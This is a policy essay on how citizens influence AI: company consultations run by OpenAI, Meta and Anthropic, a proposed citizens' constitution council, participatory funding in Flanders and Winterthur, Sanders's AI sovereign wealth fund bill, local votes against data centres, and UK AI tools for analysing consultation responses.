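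OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what the ten winning teams learned, out of nearly 1,000 that applied from 113 countries. One team developed guidelines that each had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information. People recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day.

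That last finding is a problem for any company that asks the public once and treats the answer as settled. Participants in one project seem to have recognized this, since 85% of them on average supported a clause requiring regular updates to the policy as AI's capabilities grew.

OpenAI formed a small "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models, and ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, reports the fullest results. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model given the Model Spec ranked the same answers, and researchers looked for places where its rankings differed from the participants'.

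People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure is based on pairs of answers, as is common when comparing rankings, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI warned that the ranking model had been trained on earlier data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Model Spec. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

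OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Because the company's rules actually changed, this is the clearest case of influence among these exercises. But OpenAI chose the prompts and decided what the answers implied, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It also warned that it was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules, which users and business customers cannot override.

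OpenAI had a reasonable case for keeping a veto. Someone ranking four answers to a political question is thinking about one conversation, while the company has to consider whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate voters on a huge scale. Participants could have weighed that risk too if OpenAI had explained it and given them time to discuss it. OpenAI has since described such feedback as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but a survey that the company interprets itself may not be enough to do that.

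### Meta's Community Forums

Meta asked people to deliberate rather than vote on short statements. It worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs deliberative polls, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. In their first forum, in 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The forum showed that a company could organise online discussions among people on every inhabited continent, though its topic had little to do with AI's limits.

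The next forum, in 2023, was about generative AI. According to Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses the lab, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in groups of about ten, moderated by software. They questioned experts who disagreed with one another. The agenda covered which sources chatbots should use, whether they should remember past conversations or use a person's online activity, how human they should seem, and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships.

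Each country also had a control group that did not deliberate. The assemblies in Snohomish County and elsewhere had no such comparison, so these forums are better evidence that discussion and information change opinions. After deliberating, participants had a more positive view of AI's impact, especially those who had known little about it. The views of people who used AI and people who did not also moved closer together. Stanford CDDRL describes a separate deliberative poll by Arnesen and colleagues, also with a control group, on using AI in refugee placement, welfare-to-work schemes and parole. Participants in that poll also became more supportive overall after learning about the specific uses.

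A control group can show that the event caused the change, but not which part of it did. People may have lost unfounded fears, or the briefing material may have explained the benefits better than the risks. The distinction matters more when the sponsor sells the product. An independent organiser could test the material's effect by giving some groups material written by the technology's critics and comparing the results.

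A second forum on generative AI followed in 2024. According to Landemore, participants in the two forums discussed how transparent chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences and how long they should keep data. Meta did not ask whether it should release more capable models, or under what conditions. Stanford's announcement of the 2023 results says they will inform research and policy recommendations, but it does not name any decision that Meta changed.

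Events in 2025 made the forums look even less influential. Reuters reported in August that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta then removed the passage. The company had consulted people in four countries about romance with chatbots two years earlier, but its staff had written these rules privately. In September, Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, called the reporting a reminder that small groups often set the rules for AI behind closed doors. Siu helps to run the Stanford lab that organised Meta's forums, which gives the criticism some weight.

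Siu considers voluntary experiments insufficient and wants policymakers to create incentives for companies to consult the public. The lab's next project was a joint forum on AI agents, planned for autumn 2025. Siu named Cohere, DoorDash, Oracle, PayPal, Meta and Microsoft among the participants, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A joint forum makes it harder for any one sponsor to control the questions, and Siu hoped it would help develop common industry standards. It still depended on companies choosing to take part and to act on the results.

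### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked a fixed set of questions, including what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and followed up on their answers. Claude then sorted the interviews into categories.

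The most common hope was to do better work (19%), and 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), damage to jobs and the economy (22%), and loss of human autonomy (22%). People could name several worries, so these figures overlap.

This method collected people's views very quickly, whereas Snohomish County took 11 months to get recommendations from 29 people. But the respondents were volunteers who already used Claude, so the results do not represent people who avoid AI. The volunteers also could not hear evidence or respond to one another. They described their hopes and fears but did not choose between possible rules. Knowing that someone fears losing autonomy, for example, does not show whether they want Claude to refuse more requests or fewer.

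Anthropic says that the findings from its interviews "help shape how we build Claude", and its *Societal Impacts* page says it turns its research into changes to Claude's behaviour, new tests and product improvements. Neither statement includes an example of a change that came from these interviews. The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) draws on the interviews, quoting a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother and describing a lawyer in India who began reading *Hamlet*. It uses these stories, which may well be typical of many users, as evidence of AI's benefits rather than as advice to the company.

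### Who sets the agenda

In a speech, DemNext's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, criticised such exercises for their agenda, advisory status and narrow samples. She considers the companies' experiments useful building blocks, but asked whether processes commissioned by the organisations they are meant to govern could be genuine oversight, or were just a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

| Process | What people were asked | What was off the table | What the company changed |
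|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Which rules a chatbot should follow | Trade-offs between rules; release and pace | One principle, on disability |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | How assistants should handle sensitive requests | Deployment; AI's economic effects | Set up a research team |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | Which of four answers is best | Release and pace; in practice, most top-level rules | Some parts of the Model Spec |
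| Meta's forums, 2022–24 | Harassment in virtual reality; how chatbots should behave | Whether and when to release models | Nothing that Stanford specifies |
| Stanford's joint forum, planned for 2025 | What people want from AI agents | Anything outside the shared agenda | Nothing known |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Hopes, fears and experiences | Choices between specific rules | Nothing that Anthropic specifies |

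She is right about the agenda in every case. No company asked the public whether to build a more capable model, how fast to build it, or what safety threshold it should meet before release. Participants did sometimes have freedom within the chosen subject. The public wrote most of the statements on Polis, whereas people in OpenAI's 2025 study could only react to prompts the company selected.

All of these exercises produced only advisory results, which puts them at Level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. The quality of their samples varied. Stanford recruited scientific samples in four countries for Meta's 2023 forum, while OpenAI required its participants to read English and Anthropic interviewed only its own users.

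The companies can fairly answer that these exercises were experiments, and that without them their staff would have written all the rules alone. OpenAI said its grants were meant to complement government regulation, not replace it. Siu adds that deliberation can reveal problems that a company's own teams miss, and the lower bias of the model trained on the public's rules supports this. The companies also published more than they had to. Huang and colleagues released their data and code, and OpenAI released its participants' answers, so outsiders can check the researchers' interpretations.

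None of this justifies giving a company an unlimited right to ignore the outcome. It could publish its grounds for a veto beforehand, such as a legal conflict or a serious safety risk, and give its reasons each time it vetoes a proposal. OpenAI came closest by admitting that it had rejected some proposals. Public input has become much quicker and cheaper to collect since 2023, so cost is no longer a very good excuse for leaving the public out of the larger decisions. Landemore has called on the companies to use their reach to hold a global consultation.

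### A council that would choose constitutions

Facebook, now Meta, once let users vote on certain policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, most voters wanted to keep this system, but fewer than 1% of users took part, and Facebook abolished it. Sortition avoids this problem because a small representative group can decide without a high turnout.

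*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would complete three months of training on AI and then serve for two years. The council would choose three constitutions from a pool of candidates, and any company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

The council would select from constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations, or members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures online. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would check each one for gaps and serious risks but would have no vote. The chosen constitutions would last two years, though CAISI could call the council back earlier if AI's capabilities had outgrown them. The next council could keep, amend or replace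 them.

Choosing between constitutions is a sensible job for citizens now that these are long, reasoned documents. Citizens can compare three or four complete texts and ask how models trained on each one behave, which would avoid surprises like the chatbot that refused to tell a scary story. But whoever writes the candidate texts largely sets the agenda. If nearly all of them came from AI companies, the council might only be choosing which company's values to approve. The petition route helps, but a group that can collect 100,000 signatures and write a workable constitution would probably have money and expertise behind it.

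The council would also rely on government and industry experts for training, and on CAISI for evidence. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so an administration that disliked a candidate could influence how officials described the candidate's risks. Independent evaluators and witnesses chosen by the members would reduce that danger.

Frazier's plan would bind only the government, as a buyer, so companies could give up federal contracts or train separate models for other customers on different rules. Frazier expects few to refuse such lucrative business, and thinks that large private customers would come to prefer the same standard. That is plausible for a company that depends on government work, but less so for one that earns nearly all its money elsewhere. The council's standard would also need to cover specialised models explicitly, because governments may want them for security work.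 Anthropic, for example, wrote its current constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised ones do not fully fit it.

Compliance would be harder to judge than in most government purchasing. An official can check whether a vehicle meets an emissions limit, but any finding that a model "adheres" to a document about honesty and good character depends on which situations the testers try. The council would need published tests for each constitution, and probably a right to see the results.

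Even a council that worked perfectly would decide only how models behave. A company could fully follow its chosen constitution while building much more capable systems as fast as it liked. Frazier's method could address this if the government also made its contracts depend on limits to the pace of development or on conditions for release, but the council would then need a much broader mandate than choosing constitutions.

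## Citizens' say over money, ownership and sites for AI

A company needs capital, land and electricity to build more powerful AI models, whatever rules those models follow. Citizens could influence the supply of these by choosing which AI projects get public money, owning part of the companies, or refusing to let a data centre into their town. All of these are funding decisions, and some are already binding.

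### Choosing AI projects in Flanders

The amai! programme in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, gives citizens a part in every stage of funding AI research. Duerinckx, Bers and colleagues (2026), in *From Idea to Impact*, describe four phases:

1. Citizens put forward questions that they want AI research to answer.
2. Universities, companies, public bodies and civil society groups form teams, which work with citizens to turn these ideas into proposals.
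3. Experts review the proposals, the public votes on them, and citizens' juries (small groups that examine the proposals before judging them) help to make the selection. The criteria are value to society, innovation in AI and the degree of citizen participation.
4. The winning teams carry out their projects with citizens' help.

The amai! programme does unusually well on the agenda test because citizens ask their questions before experts draft the options. But voters can only choose among AI projects, and can't vote to spend the money on something else, such as nurses.

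The outcome depends on how a programme like this combines the verdicts of the experts, the open vote and the jury. If experts strike out weak proposals first, the public chooses only among those that remain. An open vote tends to favour teams with many friends and a good mailing list. A jury can correct for that if its members hear the case for every proposal, including those that nobody campaigned for.

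Duerinckx and colleagues, who work for the organisations behind amai!, acknowledge that once a grant runs out, teams struggle to find follow-up funding, keep people involved and get their results into policy or practice. The programme is good evidence that citizens can share in choosing research, but weaker evidence that their choices lead to better research. To test whether they do, a funder could let citizens and experts choose separately from the same pool of proposals, fund some of each group's favourites, and compare the projects a few years later.

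### How the voting rule divides the money

Residents who vote on projects like these are doing a kind of participatory budgeting, and the rule for counting their votes can affect the outcome as much as the votes themselves. Suppose a programme has 100 to spend and ten voters, each of whom may support any number of projects.

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Six voters |
| B | 50 | The same six voters |
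| C | 40 | The other four voters |

The simplest rule is to fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out. That pays for A and B, so six people get everything they wanted and four get nothing.

Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, describe an alternative called the method of equal shares:

1. Each voter receives an equal part of the budget, here 10, which can pay only for projects that the voter supports.
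2. The method starts with the project that has the most votes. A and B are tied, so suppose it takes A. A's six supporters hold 60 between them and split the cost of 50, paying 8.33 each.
3. The same six people now have 1.67 each, or 10 in total, which is far too little for B.
4. C's four supporters hold 40 between them, exactly the cost of C.

The method therefore funds A and C, and everyone gets one project they supported. However, it leaves 10 unspent and satisfies fewer wishes overall. A and C satisfy ten, while A and B would satisfy 12 (two for each of six people). Someone who wants to satisfy as many wishes as possible should prefer the simple count. The method of equal shares is better if each person is entitled to direct an equal part of the money, which seems the more natural view of a budget that everyone pays into. If C were a tool for sign language users, a simple count might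 never fund it, no matter how many rounds the programme held.

The Swiss city of Winterthur has tried the method on culture grants. For the 2023–24 round, organisers sent 300 invitations to randomly selected residents, and 37 accepted. They drew up their own criteria, received 134 applications and shortlisted 56. On the final day, the 35 members present could change the budget on a screen and see at once which projects the method would fund. They used the method to allocate half the money, which funded 18 projects, and allocated the other half by discussion, which funded another 17. The grants totalled 381,500 Swiss francs.

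The committee's members made a real decision about money and chose how much of it to leave to an algorithm. The procedure is not specific to culture, so a public funder could use it for AI research. The sums would probably still be small, because governments rarely hand large budgets to a few dozen residents.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Public ownership of AI companies would involve far more money. The most ambitious proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which U.S. Senate records list as S. 4825, introduced on 18 June 2026.

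The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a new tax on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or AI services. The last category covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that also does other business, such as Google, would have to separate the two kinds of business within 90 days.

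Each company would pay the tax in newly issued shares, until the government held half of the total. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. It would have to issue 100 new ones to the government, so someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

Sanders's tax, which he calls one-time, would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for its employees. Suppose a company worth $200 billion raises $20 billion from investors. The public's half grows from $100 billion to $110 billion at no cost to the public, and the earlier private shareholders' stake shrinks from $100 billion to $90 billion. This would make raising money much more expensive for the existing owners, which could slow AI development even if the government never used its votes.

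Seven commissioners would manage the shares. With the Senate's consent, the president would appoint four of them, including the chair, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader, and the other three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. The bill sets no minimum length for the lists, so a leader could leave the president very little choice. At most four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Recent employees of the covered companies could not serve.

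The commissioners would cast the fund's votes and place as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do this even if it hurt other shareholders financially, and those shareholders would have no legal claim against them. With half the votes, the fund could block anything that needs a majority, but it would need at least one ally to pass anything. If a company's board had to approve the release of a new model, the public's directors might be able to hold it back on safety grounds.

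### Would citizens decide anything?

The bill gives citizens no vote, assembly or other direct role. They would influence the fund only by electing the president and Congress, as with any federal agency. Several descriptions suggest a larger role for the public. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an opinion piece published before the bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders promises the public "a direct role" in AI's future. An official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* and a press release from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, are also less precise than the bill's text. The libertarian magazine Reason, which is critical of the bill, made a different mistake in its headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

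| Description | Bill text |
|---|---|
| The public gets a direct role (Sanders) | Seven appointed commissioners hold the votes |
| Congress provides a bipartisan list of names (press release) | The majority leader and the Speaker draw up the lists, and for five of the seven seats they must consult senior members of both parties |
| The fund pays out 5% of its value every year (summary) | Congress may spend up to 5%, if it passes a further law to do so |
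| Everyone gets $1,000 a month (Reason) | No fixed payment; about $1,000 a year at Sanders's estimate |

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would come to $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million people. Paying $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year and empty the fund in less than two years.

Even $1,030 is close to a maximum, because the bill deducts the fund's running costs and lets Congress spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments. The source of the cash is also unclear. Under the bill, payments must not require the sale of the fund's shares, so the companies would have to pay dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same amount per share, bringing the total to about $700 billion a year. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*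 (Schena, 2026) describes AI companies as "high-growth and cash-hungry", so large dividends seem unlikely. The commissioners could choose to sell shares, but the public would then lose some of its votes.

The bill does better on the information test. At least once a quarter, the commissioners would have to publish all their votes, and once a year they would have to publish a report on the directors' main positions. Private shareholders in AI companies seldom publish anything similar. Citizens could guide the fund more directly if the law let an assembly write the fund's voting policy. The assembly could decide, for instance, what evidence of safety a company must provide before the public's directors approve a release, and the commissioners would apply the policy case by case. Neither Sanders nor the bill's critics have proposed this.

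### The case for public stakes

Sanders mainly argues that AI companies built their models on books, songs, journalism and conversations that belong to everyone, mostly without permission or payment, so the public is owed a share of the wealth. He quotes Sam Altman's remark that the models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge".

This is a reasonable argument for some payment, but it does not show why the share should be half. It also supports more than a national fund. If the knowledge is humanity's, a novelist in Nigeria has the same claim as one in Vermont, but the bill would benefit only people in the United States. The comparison with oil helps explain both the plan's appeal and its weakness. Oil lies under a particular country and runs out, whereas a company can train a model on a book without taking it from anyone.

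A second argument, about power, is stronger. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that the real issue is whether the public will have a meaningful say in how a few companies remake work and public debate. It points out that governments elsewhere own parts of companies such as Volkswagen and Renault without having abolished the market. A large shareholder can also respond to a new danger before Congress gives regulators power over it, because a director can raise it at the next board meeting.

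The companies have encouraged the idea too. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI. The bill also lists Elon Musk among the fund's industry supporters, although his quoted remark is about government cheques and does not mention a fund. None of them has endorsed giving up half of their shares. Moon (2026) reports that Altman was floating a 5% stake for the US government in July. By Sanders's estimates, a stake of that size would pay about $103 a person each year at the same payout rate.

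### The case against them

The American Action Forum fears that companies would compete through political connections instead of good products. They could use these connections to win contracts or to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, and the other directors might vote the government's way for fear of retaliation. These risks are realistic, since the Trump administration has already combined shareholdings with pressure on companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic are already close to the government even without public shareholders, so the bill would add to an existing problem.

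The think tank's more specific objection is that one owner would hold half of every competing company. US law generally bars the same person from serving as a director of two competitors, to prevent collusion. The bill forbids the commissioners from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, but this seems hard to enforce when all the public's directors have the same instructions.

For people who want AI development to slow down, though, a common owner could be an advantage. A shareholder with half the votes in every company could slow them all at once and remove much of the fear of rivals that Landemore and Tang describe, at least among American companies. The bill's ban on coordination might make this illegal, even though its sponsor wants the public to be able to "slow it down". Any redraft should consider this conflict.

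Public ownership could also lead the government to oppose limits on AI. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that companies may want a fund as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Voters who receive payments from the fund would also have a reason to oppose regulation. If a strict safety law cut the companies' share prices by 20%, a payment of $1,030 would eventually fall to about $820. Many people would accept that, but a candidate could easily campaign against "the party that cut your cheque". The bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, but the government could still protect them in less direct ways.

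Existing funds avoid some of this danger by spreading their investments. Norway's fund puts oil money into thousands of companies around the world, so that the country depends less on oil. An AI fund that had to keep its shares would instead tie the public's income to a single industry. Even when a fund lasts, its payments can vary greatly. Alaska's fund paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,312 a year later.

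### Stakes that governments already hold

The Trump administration has bought stakes in companies without setting up a fund. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, counts 30 deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion, in industries such as defence, energy, chips and critical minerals. The government obtained about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for a grant it had already promised, and Wilkins and Tucker report that the stake is now worth five times what the government paid. They support public ownership but object that public debate has played little or no part in these deals. The government has not earmarked the income for any purpose, such as supporting workers who lose their jobs to AI.

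In June 2026, President Trump extended the idea of a public stake to AI. He planned to meet AI executives about "giving back something to the public", and promised that the public would become "very rich". Vice President Vance also indicated support. But *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism for such a plan existed. Trump and Sanders agree that the public should share in the gains, but they differ on who should control the shareholder votes. Trump's deals leave them with the executive branch, while Sanders would give them to commissioners whom the president could not easily dismiss.

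Canada has gone further with a national AI company. On 29 October 2026 its government announced an investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto-based developer of AI models. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, puts the company's value at $36 billion, so the stake is probably under 5%. Prime Minister Mark Carney presented the investment as a way to get secure AI built in Canada "for the benefit of Canadians". Canadians own these shares only through their government. They did not vote on the purchase, and a holding that small would give even the government little control.

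The Sanders bill has poor prospects. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, although the general idea had supporters in both parties. Democrats take over in January 2027, but the bill lapses with the old Congress, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it. In one survey, 69% of the public supported the plan, but that support has not yet been tested by a campaign against it.

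### Refusing a data centre

Many Americans have already used a third way to influence AI's resources, by voting against the data centres it runs in. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states. Counts can differ because some measures cover all large developments and mention data centres only as one kind.

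McCauley (2026) reported in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, that voters had decided 47 measures related to data centres that year by mid-November, and that 46 of the results limited data centres. In Ohio, ten cities and villages backed by the campaign group Conserve Ohio voted to restrict large data centres in their charters, several by more than 70%. An industry-funded group had spent heavily in the state.

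Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception in November. Its voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large development. The vote was hardly an endorsement of data centres, because the measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that the council had already made room for in 2025. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the mayor, who opposed the measure, resisted calling the result a simple referendum on data centres.

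Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, were more favourable. On 1 December they allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction, according to Platt (2026), *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. They voted on two separate measures, which brings the year's total to 46 against data centres and three in favour. The company normally repays bonds of this kind, while the city issues them in its own name and provides a tax advantage, so the risk to voters was smaller than the sum suggests.

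These votes do better than citizens' assemblies on two of the four tests of meaningful input. Residents often set the agenda themselves by collecting signatures, and the results are usually binding. In Clarksville, 425 signatures on each measure were enough to force a vote on what the council had approved. The votes are weaker on information because campaigns give voters slogans from both sides and little chance to question an engineer. Revision is also limited, since a town can repeal a ban later but can't easily remove a data centre once it is built.

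### What the ballots can stop

The measures differ a good deal in how much they prevent.

| Measure | Example | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Mandan, North Dakota, votes on 15 December on banning data centres of 25 megawatts or more | Smaller data centres, or any size beyond the city's territory |
| Pause | Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium | Construction after it ends |
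| Voter approval | Janesville, Wisconsin, put to voters a rule that they must approve any project over $450 million on one former industrial site | A cheaper project, or one that voters like |
| Vote on financing | Clarksville, Arkansas | The building itself, paid for in another way |

Courts and state governments can also overrule local voters. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that business groups sued when one city put a data centre measure on the ballot, and that the judge let the vote go ahead but warned that the result might not stand. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause until November 2027, but MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Her elected successor has called for a pause, so this could soon change. Conserve Ohio wants a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, and Ballotpedia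 News reports that it is now aiming for the 2027 ballot.

It is too early to know whether the blocked projects will move elsewhere. The November votes took place only a month ago, and many of the bans were precautions in towns where nobody had yet applied to build. Most cancelled projects will probably move as long as enough other sites are available, so local refusals do little to limit AI until they become very common. After that, each additional refusal matters a great deal. For example, if developers want to build ten data centres and have thirty suitable sites, each in a different town, five refusals would still let them build all ten, perhaps a few months later and at slightly higher cost, while twenty-five would leave room for only five.

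Statewide bans and electricity shortages would bring that point closer. Before then, the main effect may be on where data centres are built. Towns that can organise a petition will keep them out, and poorer or less organised places will get more of them. The best way to test this would be to follow each rejected project for a few years and record whether the developer built it elsewhere, made it smaller or gave up.

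Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes these votes to anger over utility costs and pollution. Like the candidates' campaigns, the votes were mostly not about the dangers of frontier AI. A company could satisfy residents who fear higher bills or noise by building its own power plant and paying for quieter cooling, and still train the same models at the data centre.

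### How the sums compare

Citizens have the most direct control over the smallest amounts.

| Project or fund | Amount | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Winterthur's culture grants | 381,500 Swiss francs | Residents chosen by lot |
| Canada's stake in Cohere | Up to $1.6 billion (Canadian) | The federal government |
| Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres | Approaching a projected $3.3 billion | The state legislature |
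| One data centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle | $15 billion | The companies, with local permits |
| 30 US government shareholdings, mostly outside AI | $27 billion | Federal agencies |
| Sanders's proposed fund | $7 trillion | Appointed commissioners |

The campus, which Ballotpedia News describes as four buildings on 670 acres, would cost more than 30,000 times what Winterthur's residents gave out. Two such campuses would cost more than all 30 of the federal government's shareholdings combined. Governments spend more on AI than these examples show, for instance through research grants and defence contracts, but private spending is much larger. Zuckerman writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending hundreds of billions of dollars of investors' money on computers and energy.

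Citizens who controlled every public research grant for AI could pay for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent safety tests or tools for small languages. They could also refuse subsidies, which can be larger than a national investment in an AI company, as the Texas tax exemption shows. But they could not stop a company from training a more capable model with its investors' money, and losing a research grant might make little difference to such a company.

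However much capital a company has, it still needs land and electricity. In Harwood, 430 people voted on how the city should review projects that can cost billions. Yet a town can usually only approve or reject a building, and has no say in what the computers inside it do. To gain more influence, a council could offer land or a tax break only to companies that let independent evaluators test their models before release. The decision about the site would then also be about AI's limits. A town that tried this alone would probably lose the project to its neighbour. A state would have a better chance, particularly one with plenty of spare electricity, if its courts accepted model safety as a proper condition for a building permit.

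## AI tools that summarise and mediate public discussion

The citizens' assembly in Snohomish County took 11 months to report on AI, although its members met on only six days. AI tools could speed up such a process, and several governments already use them. They help most with steps that would otherwise take people weeks of reading or writing.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
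|---|---|---|
| Recruit | Drawing a balanced sample | Waiting for people to reply |
| Inform | Translating, simplifying documents, answering questions | Reading, thinking and checking the AI's answers |
| Discuss | Running many small groups at once | Each person's own hours in the discussion |
| Summarise | Nearly all of it | Checking the result |
| Draft | Writing versions for people to compare | Criticism and voting |
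| Decide | Very little | Negotiation, debate and votes in a council or parliament |
| Carry out | Some paperwork | Legislation, budgets, hiring and enforcement |

AI barely shortens some steps, such as recruitment. Snohomish's organisers posted 15,000 letters to fill 40 places, or 375 letters per place. Recruiting an assembly of 10,000 people the same way would take 3.75 million letters, and using software to read the replies would not make them arrive sooner.

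AI mediators read what participants say and draft statements that the participants might all accept. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that these mediators can handle thousands of opinions at once, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Some researchers propose giving that work to AI agents too.

### How much time does AI save?

In public discussion, governments use AI mostly to summarise what people say. A ministry that asks for comments may get tens of thousands of answers in people's own words. Analysts usually read some of them, list the themes they find, then mark which themes appear in each of the rest. Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, automates most of this. It drafts a list of themes from all the answers, officials edit the list, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) then assigns themes to each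 answer.

In 2025 officials used the AI tool Consult for the Independent Water Commission's review of water industry regulation. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

The rest of the process took much longer. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, people had eight weeks to respond to the Independent Water Commission's *Call for Evidence* (2025), which closed on 23 April. The final summary of responses is dated 21 July (Independent Water Commission, 2025), about 145 days after the call opened.

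Figures from another British tool allow a rough estimate of the time saved. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that CAT has saved about 15,000 hours of work on 200,000 responses, or 4.5 minutes each. At that rate, AI would have saved 3,750 hours on the water responses, which is ten weeks' work for ten people. If the summary would otherwise have come out ten weeks later, AI shortened the process by about a third, from 215 days to 145.

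A faster AI system would hardly improve on that. Computer engineers know the problem as Amdahl's law:

*speed-up of the whole process = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)*

Here *s* is the share of the total time that one step used to take, and *k* is how many times faster that step has become. If sorting took a third of the time, making it 1,000 times faster would make the whole process about 1.5 times faster, and so would making it a million times faster.

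Even a saving of a third may be an overestimate, because departments often have staff read only a sample of the responses to a very large consultation. In those cases, the main benefit of AI is that every response gets some attention. The French climate convention, which received more contributions than its members could consider, could have used such a tool.

The financial savings are also estimates. The Department for Transport puts them at 50–70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which it assumes would otherwise be £80,000 to £100,000. It based this on rough costs and its researchers' experience, not on a trial comparing the same job done with and without AI. Across government, officials expect Consult to save up to 75,000 days of analysis a year, worth £20 million. But Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes Consult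 as still being tested on a small number of live consultations, with a wider roll-out planned for 2027.

The low cost may matter more than the speed. A ministry that can sort 50,000 answers for £240 could publish its draft rules and consult the public again, or repeat the question each year as AI changes. That would help with revision, the test that ordinary consultations fail outright, but the ministry would still have to be willing to consult again.

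### How accurate is the sorting?

Evaluators usually measure accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that a human reviewer accepts) with recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

If the tool marks an answer with themes A and B, and the reviewer thinks it contains A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and the F1 score is 0.8.

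| Test | Tool against people | People against each other | Did reviewers start from the AI's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured | Yes |
| Consult, UK benefits reform | 0.816 | 0.710 | Yes |
| CAT, live consultations | 0.93 | Not measured | Yes |
| CAT, blind test | 0.75 | Measured with other statistics | No |

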